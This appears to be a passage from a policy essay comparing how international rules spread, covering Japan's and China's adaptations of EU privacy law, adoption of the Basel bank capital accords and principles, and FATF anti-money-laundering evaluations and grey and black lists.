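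A country can lose the status in two ways. The Commission reviews its decisions periodically and can suspend, amend or repeal them. The Court of Justice can also annul them, and it has twice annulled decisions approving arrangements under which American companies volunteered to follow a list of European principles. It struck down the first, Safe Harbor, in 2015 because the needs of American security agencies took priority over the principles. It struck down the successor, Privacy Shield, in the 2020 judgment known as Schrems II because American surveillance law was not limited to what was necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy. Both times the companies' promises were close to European law, but the arrangement failed because of the state's power over the data.

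### Japan: a different law with five additions

In 2014, Greenleaf described Japan's 2003 privacy act as producing "ritual observances", with little sign that anyone enforced it. Amendments in 2015 brought the act closer to European law by creating an independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, and giving people enforceable rights. But the act kept its own design. For instance, it sorts information into tiers, and people's right to see and correct their data covered only one tier.

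Japan won approval by supplementing the act instead of rewriting it again. In June 2018 the Cabinet authorised the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, to issue stricter rules for data from particular foreign countries, and three days later the regulator adopted rules for data from the EU. Its *Supplementary Rules under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2019) make five changes. They bind every company that receives EU data under the adequacy decision, and the regulator and the courts can enforce them.

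| Subject | Japanese law in 2019 | Added rule for data from the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Includes race, creed, medical history and criminal record | Also covers sex life, sexual orientation and trade-union membership |
| Rights to see and correct data | Do not cover data due for deletion within six months | Cover data whatever its deletion date |
| Purpose of use | The receiving company specifies its purpose | The company must record the purpose for which it received the data and stay within it |
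| Sending data on to a third country | Allowed with consent, to an approved country, or to a recipient that meets set standards or holds an international certificate | Consent requires information about the transfer, and a contract or similar binding arrangement must replace the certificate |
| Anonymised data | The company may keep details of how it removed the identities, if it keeps them secure | The company must make re-identification impossible for anyone, including by deleting those details |

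Companies therefore have to tag data that came from Europe or store it separately. A firm in Tokyo that holds personnel files from its French and Japanese offices must treat union membership as sensitive in the French files but not in the Japanese ones.

Schwartz uses this case to dispute the view that the EU imposes its rules unilaterally. The Commission negotiated with Japan for two years and accepted a law built differently from its own. Japan also recognised the EU's law as equivalent, the first time such approval was mutual. Japanese exporters did not follow the pattern Bradford's theory predicts, in which companies adopt European rules first and then lobby for them at home. Schwartz argues that Japan's government acted on its own judgement, much as it had over its civil code in the 1890s. Safe Harbor likewise came from an American official, David Aaron, before American companies had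 much experience of European rules. Schwartz adds that the EU borrowed ideas too, such as data protection by design from Ontario. The EU's single general law is also easier for another country to copy than the many American statutes, each for a single industry.

Schwartz is persuasive about the process but less so about the balance of power. The EU could block transfers of data on several hundred million consumers, and Japan, not the EU, wrote new rules for its companies. The EU's judges also allow less accommodation than its negotiators can offer. The year after Schwartz's article appeared, the EU's Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield, one of the article's two main examples.

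### Whether the additions work

The Supplementary Rules have been adopted and are binding, but there is much less evidence of compliance. The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) found that the Japanese regulator had received no complaints under the rules and had opened no investigations of its own. The regulator preferred guidance to binding orders. The webpage for a helpline for Europeans listed it as available in "Japanese only". Complaints could be absent because everyone complied or because nobody was looking for violations, and the Commission urged the regulator to carry out the random checks it was considering.

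The review also found that Japan had since extended two of the additions to all personal data, one on short-lived data and the other on informed consent to transfers abroad. Supporters of detailed rules can point to this as a case of rules written to satisfy a foreign government becoming ordinary Japanese law. The Commission confirmed the approval and switched to reviewing it every four years.

On 10 July 2026 Japan's parliament amended the act again, making it easier to use personal data for AI development while strengthening safeguards against misuse, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reported. According to *個人情報侵害に道/保護法改定 “ＡＩ開発で提供”/共産党は反対* (2026) in しんぶん赤旗, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposed the bill, organisations will be able to pass on sensitive data such as medical histories for AI development or statistics, with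 names attached and without consent.

The other half of the amendment addresses the weakness Greenleaf had noticed. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview about the bill, the legal scholar Katsuya Uga explains that the regulator could normally issue an order only after a company had ignored a recommendation and serious harm to people's rights was imminent. It had issued one emergency order in twenty years. The amendment lowers the threshold to a risk of serious harm, though Uga regrets that lawmakers limited the new financial penalties and left out collective lawsuits. For European data, the Supplementary Rules had already made orders easier to issue by treating an unjustified refusal to follow a recommendation as an imminent and serious infringement. As of the 2023 review, there had been no occasion to use that provision.

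The AI exception could cause trouble with the EU, but Japan has a precedent for avoiding it. When Japan introduced "pseudonymised" data, which companies may use more freely inside the firm, the Commission raised questions, and in March 2023 the Japanese regulator restricted such use of European data to statistical purposes. Japan could likewise keep European data out of the AI exception. The EU may not press hard, since the Commission itself proposed in November 2025 to loosen parts of the GDPR for AI development.

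### China: similar provisions and a different state

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. Its general principles are similar to the GDPR's. Organisations must handle data lawfully, for a clear and reasonable purpose, and collect no more than that purpose needs. People can see, correct, move and delete their data, and risky uses require an impact assessment. The maximum fine for a company is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, compared with 4 per cent of turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater, under the GDPR. The important differences concern lawful bases, transfers abroad, the regulator and the state's own use of data.

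| Subject | GDPR | China's law |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful bases | A closed list of six, including the organisation's "legitimate interests" | Seven entries, without legitimate interests. New ones include staff management, public health emergencies and news reporting. The last covers any other case that laws or administrative regulations provide for |
| Transfers abroad | Free to countries with an adequacy decision, otherwise mainly under contracts or similar safeguards | An official security assessment, a certificate or the regulator's standard contract. Operators of critical infrastructure and very large data holders must store data in China |
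| Regulator | An independent authority in each member state, which the government may not instruct | The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates, and ministries and local governments supervise their own fields |
| The state's own processing | Covers most public bodies. Police work falls under a separate EU law, and national security lies outside EU law | Covers state bodies, which must act within their legal powers. They need not inform people if secrecy rules apply or if notice would impede their duties |

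China's list of lawful bases is stricter for companies than Europe's in one respect. A European firm may use data without consent if it can show that its interests outweigh the person's. Chinese law has no such basis, so firms there need consent more often. They must also obtain separate consent before publishing personal data, handling sensitive data or sending data abroad on the basis of consent. The last entry on the list favours the state, because it lets the government create a new lawful basis by regulation without amending the statute.

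Under the GDPR, European officials check whether individuals will still be protected after their data is transferred abroad. Chinese officials check this too, but their security assessment also considers risks to national security and the public interest. A Chinese organisation needs official approval before it gives stored data to a foreign court or police force. The GDPR does not recognise foreign orders for data unless an international agreement supports them, but it does not require official approval for every request.

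The transfer rules are detailed, and the Cyberspace Administration adjusts the details as economic policy changes. Since March 2024, a company outside critical infrastructure has needed the assessment if it has sent abroad ordinary data about a million people or sensitive data about 10,000 in the current year. Companies that transfer ordinary data about fewer than 100,000 people need no special procedure. Detailed measures for the certificate, which companies can use instead of the contract, took effect in January 2026.

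The regulator is the part of China's law furthest from the European model. The Cyberspace Administration shares an office with a body of the Communist Party's central leadership, and it also polices online content. It does enforce the law against companies. In July 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) under this law and two others, after an investigation it had opened on national security grounds days after Didi listed its shares in New York. If a state body breaks the law, however, a superior body orders it to correct the violation, and the officials responsible face discipline. The GDPR also lets member states exempt public bodies from fines, but it keeps them under a regulator that the government does not control.

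### The "gravity assist" account

Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, explain this mixture by comparing China to a spacecraft that uses a planet's gravity to gain speed or change direction on its way elsewhere. In their account, China took the GDPR as a ready-made and respected template after earlier attempts to legislate had failed. It kept the parts that served its existing goals, such as state control over the country's networks and data, and departed from the European model when it no longer suited. Li and Chen expect the two systems to converge "at a principled level" but to diverge significantly in practice.

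Bradford attributes the GDPR's spread to market pressure and to its reputation as the best model available. These explanations fit China less well than Japan, and before the Chinese law passed, Bradford herself doubted how far European law would shape Chinese legislation. Li and Chen keep her theory but add the borrowing state's purposes as a factor.

The account describes China's case well but is hard to refute, because almost any mixture of similarity and difference would fit the metaphor. Its expectation about practice is more useful because it can be tested. Li and Chen admit that their view of the law's future is partly speculation. The Didi case and the transfer rules are consistent with that view, although neither involves the principles directly.

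### Which borrowed words changed their function

The terms Japan borrowed from European privacy law mostly serve the same purpose there. Restrictions on sending data onward are still meant to protect the person, and the wider definition of sensitive data protects the same groups as in Europe. Supervision is weaker. Japan copied the independent regulator, but for years it advised companies and seldom compelled them. Consent will also protect Japanese patients less than French ones if the AI exception does not apply to European data.

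In China, European rules on consent, access, deletion and impact assessments have kept much of their function in relations between companies and their customers, where they place duties on companies. But the rules on transferring data abroad became a tool of state security, and the supervisory authority became part of the government it would have to restrain. The principle that organisations should collect only the data they need changed less visibly. A state body judges what it needs by its own legal duties, which can be very broad.

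Principles were easier than detailed provisions to turn to another purpose because their wording could stay the same. The principle of necessity appears in both texts, and only a study of how police and ministries use data would reveal the difference. To turn the transfer rules towards security, Chinese drafters had to make visible changes, replacing adequacy with an official assessment and adding a duty to store data locally. The altered rules are the more powerful tool, though, because they give officials a procedure for stopping a particular company. Detailed procedures can also change purpose almost as quietly as principles when they end in an official's open-ended judgement, such as whether a transfer endangers the public interest.

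China's case also complicates the finding of Berkowitz and colleagues that borrowed law works better once adapted to local conditions. China adapted the GDPR, and a regulator that companies fear enforces its version with large fines. But part of what works well is a system for controlling data on behalf of the state, which was never the GDPR's aim.

### Politics and trade as the better explanation

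Japan and China had the same European model, with the same principles and detailed rules, so the form of the text cannot by itself explain why their results differed. Trade is a strong candidate explanation. Japan and the EU signed their trade agreement and announced their data arrangement on the same day in July 2018, and the Commission presents the two as complementary. Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* reports that Brazil's adequacy decision of January 2026 is part of a wider free trade partnership. In the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (2026), the EU and Kenya linked their planned mutual arrangement to digital trade and investment. China could not expect a similar reward, because EU approval would require an independent regulator and limits on state access to data. Its government was not going to accept these in exchange for easier transfers,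 so it had no reason to copy those parts faithfully.

Domestic politics explains much of the rest. Japan's ruling Liberal Democrats and several other parties voted for the AI exception because they wanted the country to be more competitive in AI. China's leaders wanted to discipline large internet companies and keep data under national control, and a European-style law helped with both.

This reading explains the differences between the two countries better than any argument about wording. The form of the text still affects how easily a government can redirect a provision and whether outsiders notice. Even so, the clearest pattern within each country is that the government accepted rules for companies more readily than rules for itself. The EU's 2019 decision covered only private businesses in Japan, and on access to data by police and security agencies, the Commission relied on written assurances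 from Japanese ministers and officials. Japan has since moved further than China, with a 2021 amendment that brought its public sector under the same act and independent regulator as private businesses.

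## Bank capital: the Basel rules and the Basel principles

European privacy law offered other countries principles and detailed rules in a single text, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published them separately. The committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that has met in Basel, Switzerland, since the 1970s. Its capital accords are detailed and numerical, while its Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision describe in general terms what a competent supervisor does. Because the same committee offered both to the whole world, we can more easily see what difference the form made. The comparison is imperfect because the accords mostly concern the conduct of banks, while the Core Principles mostly concern their supervisors.

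The Basel Committee cannot make law. Its members, who come from 28 jurisdictions including the United States, the EU, Japan and China, commit to writing the accords into their own rules, but only for internationally active banks. Other countries have made no such commitment, and the Committee has no blacklist like the one used to enforce the international rules on money laundering.

### How the capital ratio works

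A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, including profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight:

minimum capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

| Borrower | Risk weight in 1988 | Minimum capital for a loan of 1,000,000 |
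|---|---|---|
| Government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 |
| Bank in an OECD country | 20% | 16,000 |
| Household, with its home as security | 50% | 40,000 |
| Private company | 100% | 80,000 |

A bank that made all four loans would have risk-weighted assets of 1,700,000 and would need 136,000 of capital. An official can check this sum with a calculator, but the weights are crude. A sound multinational and a failing restaurant both count at 100 per cent, so a bank could charge the restaurant more interest without needing more capital.

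Basel II (2004) tried to match capital more closely to risk and gave banks two ways to do it. Under the standardised approach, the risk weight for a company depends on its credit rating, from 20 per cent for the best to 150 per cent for the worst, with 100 per cent for unrated companies. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default within a year. With the supervisor's permission, it can also estimate how much of the loan it would lose in a default. The Committee's formula then calculates the loss in a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years, subtracts the average loss, and converts the result into a capital requirement.

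Suppose the same 1,000,000 loan to a company has two and a half years to run, and the bank would lose 45 per cent of it in a default. The formula requires about 74,000 of capital if the bank puts the chance of default at 1 per cent a year, about 56,000 at 0.5 per cent, and about 40,000 at 0.25 per cent. The formula is as precise as anything in Basel I, but the bank now supplies the most important number, the chance of default, and profits when it is low. *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) reports that several banks took advantage of this before the 2008 financial crisis by using their own models to underestimate credit risk.

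Basel III, which the Committee issued in stages from 2010, kept the 8 per cent but required more of it to be common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits, and added a buffer on top. It also introduced a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and requires capital of 3 per cent of a bank's total exposures. This is the stricter test for any bank whose average risk weight is below 37.5 per cent, because 8 per cent of 37.5 per cent is 3 per cent. Its two liquidity rules are the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals, and the net stable funding ratio, which requires steadier funding over a year.

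The last part of Basel III, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, limited how far banks' own models could lower their capital requirements. Under its output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure the standardised approach would give. If the standardised approach gives 1,000 million and the bank's models give 600 million, the bank must use 725 million, and its minimum capital rises from 48 million to 58 million.

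The Core Principles, which the Committee first published in 1997 and has revised several times, contain almost no numbers. Under them, for example, a supervisor should have operational independence and should set "prudent and appropriate" capital requirements that reflect the risks banks take. For internationally active banks, the principle on capital adds that requirements should be no lower than those in the accords, so the principles depend on the detailed rules for the minimum level of capital.

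### What countries outside the Committee adopted

Formally, both the Basel rules and the Basel principles have spread almost everywhere. Hohl and colleagues describe the Core Principles as the benchmark that all jurisdictions use in developing their supervision. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have assessed countries against them since 1999, grading each principle on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. A government would find it hard to object to the principles, because they require supervisors to fit their demands to the size and risk of each bank.

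The accords also spread widely. In a May 2018 survey for the Financial Stability Institute, a training and research body at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Hohl and colleagues asked 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee what they had adopted. All 100 had some version of the risk-based capital rules. Thirty still used Basel I, ten used Basel II and sixty had the core of Basel III. Adoption of the other requirements followed a very different pattern.

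| Requirement | Jurisdictions using a Basel version | Jurisdictions using their own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based capital | 100 | 0 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 54 | 27 |
| Limits on large exposures to one borrower | 52 (14 the 2014 version, 38 an older one) | 39 |
| Leverage ratio | 16 | 4 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 15 | 1 |

Much of the Basel III total of sixty jurisdictions is due to EU law. Thirty-one of the sixty are in Europe, where 23 of the countries surveyed follow EU banking legislation. Among the 67 jurisdictions elsewhere, 29 had Basel III and 29 were still on Basel I. Twenty-five European jurisdictions let banks use internal models of credit risk, compared with only nine of the 67 others.

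Countries that were free to choose therefore adopted the fixed weights rather than the models. *Basel standards and developing countries*, from Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, likewise reports that regulators in developing countries adopt components selectively and prefer the simpler approaches. The rules on trading losses, which are among the most complex, were omitted most often. Twenty-seven of the 100 jurisdictions had none, and 26 of those were Basel I countries. Models need years of loan records, statisticians at the banks, and other statisticians at the regulator to check their work. As with the GDPR's impact assessments, copying the text saves little work if every application needs an expert.

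But simplicity alone does not explain the table, because the leverage ratio is about the simplest rule the Committee has written and only 16 jurisdictions had it. Timing is part of the explanation, since the Committee's own members were due to apply the leverage ratio and the funding ratio only from January 2018, four months before the survey, and the new limits on large exposures from 2019, whereas the liquidity coverage ratio dated from 2015. Hohl and colleagues add that the funding ratio is harder to meet in countries whose banks cannot easily borrow for long periods. The lack of a leverage ratio matters most where banks may use their own models. Of the 40 jurisdictions in the survey that allowed this, 24 had the old Basel II floor and six had the leverage ratio, which leaves ten with neither.

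Hohl and colleagues count 97 of the 100 adopters as having modified the capital rules, though they include any departure from the Basel text, even a stricter one. Some countries limit the full rules to large banks, some exempt small banks from particular rules, and some apply one modified version to every bank. Fifteen of the 29 Basel III countries outside Europe set minimum ratios above the Committee's. A numerical minimum is easy to adapt, since a cautious regulator can replace the accord's 8% with 10% and change nothing else.

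These totals depend on what counts as adoption. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network, cites an earlier survey in which 90 of 100 non-members were implementing or preparing to implement Basel II, and 81 were at one of those stages with Basel III by 2015. That survey counted any non-member working on any aspect of the accords. Hohl and colleagues classed a country under Basel III only if it had the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and at least two of the methods for measuring risk.

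The Committee has since accepted that non-members will adapt the accords. A later BIS paper on proportionality summarises the Committee's 2019 statement with a group of supervisors from non-member countries. Members must apply the whole framework to their internationally active banks, but non-members may instead adopt standards "broadly consistent with the principles" of the Basel ones. In effect, the same text now serves as detailed rules for members and as principles for everyone else.

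### Why countries copy rules that suit them badly

Basel II and III were designed for very large banks with complicated businesses. In a country where no agency rates local companies, every company gets the 100 per cent risk weight for unrated borrowers, so the standardised approach of Basel II gives company loans the same weight as Basel I did, with more paperwork. The Global Solutions Initiative lists the lack of such financial infrastructure among the main problems for poorer countries, and cites economists who doubt that the Basel standards are the best way to regulate those countries' banks.

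*The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020) uses eleven case studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America to explain why so many governments adopted the Basel accords. It attributes this to reputation and competition. Politicians who want foreign investment use the accords to signal that their banks are sound. Banks that want to open branches abroad need the supervisors there to trust their supervisor at home. Officials meet their foreign counterparts regularly and want their respect, and the IMF and World Bank give advice that favours adoption. Governments can therefore adopt the rules without believing that they suit local banks.

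The cases differ mainly in who pushed for the accords. In Pakistan, politicians, regulators and banks all favoured them. In Ghana, reforming politicians led the effort, and in Kenya and Rwanda the hope of becoming a regional financial centre played a large part. In the West African monetary union, whose eight member states share a central bank, the central bankers acted under pressure from the IMF. Bolivia adopted parts of the accords while its government also told banks where to lend. In Nigeria, strict enforcement by regulators could have exposed the weakness of the banks whose reputation the rules were meant to improve.

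Ethiopia is the exception. Its government kept foreign banks out, directed much of the country's credit itself and saw little reason to move beyond Basel I. This fits the view that incentives matter more than wording, since the Ethiopian government had the same texts as Ghana's and as much freedom to simplify them. But it is only one case, and Ethiopia differs from the other countries in many ways.

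Concern for reputation motivates countries to adopt rules much more than to apply them. Foreign investors and rating agencies can easily find out that a country has moved to Basel III, but not whether its supervisor has ever closed a politically connected bank. In the Angolan case study, the authorities adopted international standards to keep the country's access to foreign banks, while politically connected banks at home went on much as before. The chapter calls this mock compliance, a term also used in an earlier study of East Asia.

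### Mock compliance

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, the IMF, the World Bank and Western governments pressed the affected countries to adopt international standards for banking supervision, corporate governance and financial disclosure. Walter (2008), in *Governing finance*, finds varying degrees of "mock" compliance with those standards in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand.

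Walter compared the formal rules with the conduct that followed, one policy area at a time. He examined banking supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, both in Malaysia, and both plus financial disclosure in South Korea. This requires finding out how banks classify their bad loans, what the supervisor did when a bank broke a limit, and whether a company's "independent" directors owe their seats to the family that controls it.

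An invented example shows why the reported numbers are not enough. A bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and capital of 80, so it reports a ratio of exactly 8 per cent, the Basel minimum. Borrowers have stopped repaying loans of 50, but the supervisor lets the bank record the loans as healthy. If the bank wrote them off, its capital would be 30 against assets of 950, a ratio of 3.2 per cent. The bank is close to failing, even though the country has the Basel minimum in its law and the bank reports that it complies.

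Walter argues that governments choose mock compliance when both refusing a standard and enforcing it would hurt them and outsiders see only the statute. The crisis was so deep that enforcing the standards would have bankrupted many firms, and the new governance rules would have weakened the family owners who controlled much of the region's business. Governments could not openly refuse, because they needed foreign money and approval. This explanation applies to both principles and detailed rules, and Walter's cases included both. The Indonesian supervisor could fail to meet a principle about independence just as the bank in the example failed to meet a numerical requirement.

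It also suggests that real compliance requires either rules that cost firms less or outsiders who can see what happens in practice, not just what the statute says. Detailed rules help outsiders see this only if someone checks the figures used to apply them.

### What the Committee found when it checked its members

In 2012 the Committee began checking its members through a Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. One part of the programme compares each member's published rules with the accords and grades them on the four-grade scale also used for the Core Principles. China's rules received the top grade in 2013. In 2014 the United States was graded "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU exempted banks from holding capital against a type of risk on derivatives with many of their customers. Many members corrected smaller faults during the review,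 which suggests that peer review has some effect. However, the EU kept the exemption, and the Committee had no way to punish it.

These reviews are weak evidence that China took the accords more seriously than Europe did. They compare texts, and exact copying is easiest where the legislature does not argue about the text. The Committee needed a different kind of test to find out what banks did with the rules.

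The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large international banks, using their own models, assessed the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about how likely they were to default and what share of a loan would be lost if they did. They disagreed most about governments, which default so rarely that there is little data to go on.

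For some banks at the extremes, this was enough to move a capital ratio of 10 per cent by as much as two percentage points in either direction. Two banks with identical loans and 100 million of capital could report ratios of 12 per cent and 8 per cent if their models produced risk-weighted assets of 833 million and 1,250 million. Most banks differed by less. The Committee also found that most of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned, as the accord intended.

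In a companion study of trading, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), fifteen banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios of shares, bonds and derivatives. For one diversified portfolio, the highest capital requirement was more than twice the lowest. Some of the variation came from supervisors, who can make a bank multiply its model's result by a larger factor.

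All these banks followed the same detailed rules, in rich countries with experienced supervisors, and none of them was necessarily cheating. The formula specified how to turn an estimate into a capital requirement, but the banks used their own judgement to make the estimate. Kaplow's distinction applies within this single rule, because the Committee fixed part of the content in advance and each bank supplies the rest whenever it makes a loan. An AI safety requirement for developers to calculate the risk of their own models and compare it with a threshold would have the same structure, but the estimates would rest on far less data.

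The exercise also supports the case for detailed rules. The Committee could measure the disagreement because the banks had to produce numbers in a common form. It could not have run the same exercise on a duty to hold "prudent and appropriate" capital. Once it knew how large the disagreement was, it had grounds for the output floor, which limits how far a low estimate can reduce a bank's required capital.

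### When the authors do not follow their own rules

The final part of Basel III was due to apply from January 2022, but the Committee postponed it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The countries that led the drafting have been among the slowest to act. The table shows some members' progress at the beginning of December 2026.

| Member | Position on the final part of Basel III |
|---|---|
| Singapore | In force since July 2024 |
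| Switzerland | In force since January 2025 |
| EU | In force since January 2025, except the new trading rules |
| South Africa | In force since July 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Due in January 2027, with the use of internal models for trading a year later |
| United States | Not yet final |

The dates for Singapore, Switzerland, South Africa and the UK match the operational risk dates in the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* kept by ORX, an association of financial firms. Operational risk is the risk of losses from fraud, error and failed systems.

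American regulators proposed a strict version in 2023, and the banks campaigned hard against it. In March 2026 the regulators replaced it with a milder proposal (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). According to the Chinese financial news site CFi, the new plan lowers large banks' requirements by about 5 per cent, whereas the earlier one could have raised them by 20 per cent. It also leaves out the output floor, the Committee's main remedy for the disagreement between models. Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, expected a final vote that month.

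The American delay has spread to other members. Britain put off its start date while it waited to see what the United States would do. The EU twice postponed its new rules on trading risk for a similar reason, and in June 2026 the European Commission adopted three years of relief from them. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to avoid putting European banks at a disadvantage to American and British ones. According to the bank lobby AFME (2026), the rules will formally start in January 2027, but a multiplier will cancel any increase in capital until the end of 2029. The European Parliament and the member states had six months to veto the plan.

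EU lawmakers had prepared for this. According to a document from the Council of the EU, their legislation lets the Commission postpone or soften the trading rules if other countries deviate significantly from the international standard. So from the start, the EU's commitment was conditional on other countries keeping to the standard, and that condition was not met. Wilkes (2026) reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission intends to go further and permanently rewrite the rules to match the United States. Competition, one of the usual ways rules spread, can therefore also delay them, because a large market that delays gives others a reason to wait.

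Singapore, Switzerland and South Africa went ahead without the Americans. For small financial centres, a reputation for strictness may be worth more than slightly cheaper banking. The damage to countries outside the Committee is probably more limited than the headlines suggest, because the disputed provisions concern internal models and trading, and few of these countries had adopted them. The 8 per cent minimum and the definition of capital are not in doubt.

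If non-members adopt the accords to show that they meet the international standard, they need a single standard to follow, but *Basel III Fragmentation*, by the consultancy Grant Thornton, identifies three distinct regimes, in the EU, the UK and the United States. An official in Ghana who wants to reassure investors now has to decide which version of Basel III to copy, and can cite the United States as a reason to put off the decision. This is an inference from Jones's account, and no survey since 2018 as large as Hohl and colleagues' has tested it.

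Detailed rules are more vulnerable to this kind of damage than principles. Anyone can see that the American proposal has no 72.5 per cent floor, whereas a country that drifts away from the Core Principles can go on endorsing them for years before an assessor notices. Detailed rules make it easier for an exporter to check whether others comply, but they also make the exporter's own departures visible. The EU has since had the same difficulty after delaying parts of its own AI rules.

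## Anti-money-laundering: the gap between passing laws and making them work

The Basel Committee cannot punish a country that ignores its rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules on money laundering, cannot make law either, but it publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks around the world read them. It also gives each country separate ratings for its laws and for what those laws achieve. Comparing the two is the most direct way to measure the gap between adopting the rules and complying with them.

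### What the FATF demands

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as honest income. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight it, and after the attacks of September 2001 the FATF took on terrorist financing as well. It has only 40 members, two of them regional organisations, but almost all other jurisdictions have committed to its 40 Recommendations through nine regional bodies. More than 200 jurisdictions have now promised to follow the Recommendations, though most had no part in writing them.

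Many of the Recommendations are detailed rules. A country must make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes. Its banks must identify their customers, keep records for at least five years and report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence unit, a national office that analyses such reports. Recommendation 1, however, is a principle. It calls for a "risk-based approach", under which governments and banks work out where the danger is greatest and put most of their effort there. A bank must decide for itself which of its customers are riskier and look harder at them.

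### A mutual evaluation, step by step

The FATF and its regional bodies check each country through a mutual evaluation. Malaysia was one of the first countries evaluated in the current round.

A country prepares for the assessors' visit by gathering evidence, including an assessment of its own money-laundering risks. Many countries leave the risk assessment late. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) found that nearly two-thirds of a sample of 59 countries had finished theirs within a year of the visit. For more than half, it was their first.

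A team of experts from other governments then studies the laws and visits the country. The FATF and its regional body for Asia and the Pacific, the APG, assessed Malaysia jointly, and the visit took place in February 2025, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. For technical compliance, the team grades the country's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, it judges how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as "Proceeds and instrumentalities of crime are confiscated", and grades each one high, substantial, moderate or low. The technical ratings mostly measure whether a country has enacted detailed rules, while the outcomes are principles.

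Malaysia's laws were compliant or largely compliant with all 40 Recommendations, but its effectiveness was high or substantial on only six of the 11 outcomes. It did well on supervising banks and using financial intelligence, but APG (2025) reported that it had difficulty turning investigations into prosecutions and convictions. Its greatest success, recovering assets, depended partly on other countries. According to The Star's *Malaysia's 1MDB money laundering probe a significant achievement, says report* (2025), Malaysia recovered €8.11 billion between 2019 and February 2025. Three-quarters of that was linked to 1MDB, a state investment fund that insiders had looted, and most of the 1MDB money came back through civil actions and settlements abroad.

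Member governments debate and adopt the assessors' report at a meeting. They adopted Malaysia's in October 2025 and published it in December. Malaysia now has three years to complete a list of actions. One is to show a sustained increase in money-laundering prosecutions and convictions, according to FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025).

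### How a country reaches the lists

Much worse ratings lead to a review that can end with the country's name on a public list. By the criteria in the FATF's 2022 report, any one of these results was enough to trigger the review:

- 20 or more technical ratings of partially compliant or non-compliant;
- three or more such ratings among six core Recommendations, which cover the two criminal offences, terrorist sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports;
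- a low rating on six or more outcomes;
- a low or moderate rating on nine or more outcomes, with at least two of them low.

Malaysia was never close to meeting these criteria. Belgium came closer. ACAMS's *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025) reports that it was rated only moderate on nine of the 11 outcomes, but none of its ratings was low, so it didn't meet the last criterion. A country can also come under review if FATF members nominate it because they consider it dangerous, or if it refuses to let the FATF publish its evaluation in good time.

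According to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), a country on the "grey list" has agreed to fix its faults by set dates while the FATF monitors its progress. To leave the list, it must complete all or nearly all of its action plan. Monaco was added in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and left on 30 October 2026, together with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

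The "black list" is for the most serious cases. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that it currently includes Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all governments to take counter-measures against Iran and North Korea, but only to check transactions more closely for Myanmar.

A country with good laws can still be put on the grey list. Gibraltar had fixed many of its technical deficiencies by June 2022, but the FATF (2022) listed it that month, and Gibraltar committed to making its system more effective.

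### What the two ratings show

The 2022 report covers the 120 jurisdictions that the FATF and its regional bodies had evaluated since 2013. It gives the average share of good ratings, meaning "compliant" or "largely compliant" for laws and "high" or "substantial" for effectiveness.

| | FATF members | Members of regional bodies only | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance | 85% | 73% | 76% |
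| Effectiveness | 43% | 14% | 21% |

Technical compliance had been 36 per cent in 2012, so countries had improved their laws a great deal in a decade. The gap was widest where results depended on private firms. Of the countries, 52 per cent had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent applied them effectively. In 97 per cent of the countries, measures by banks and other businesses to prevent laundering had low or moderate effectiveness.

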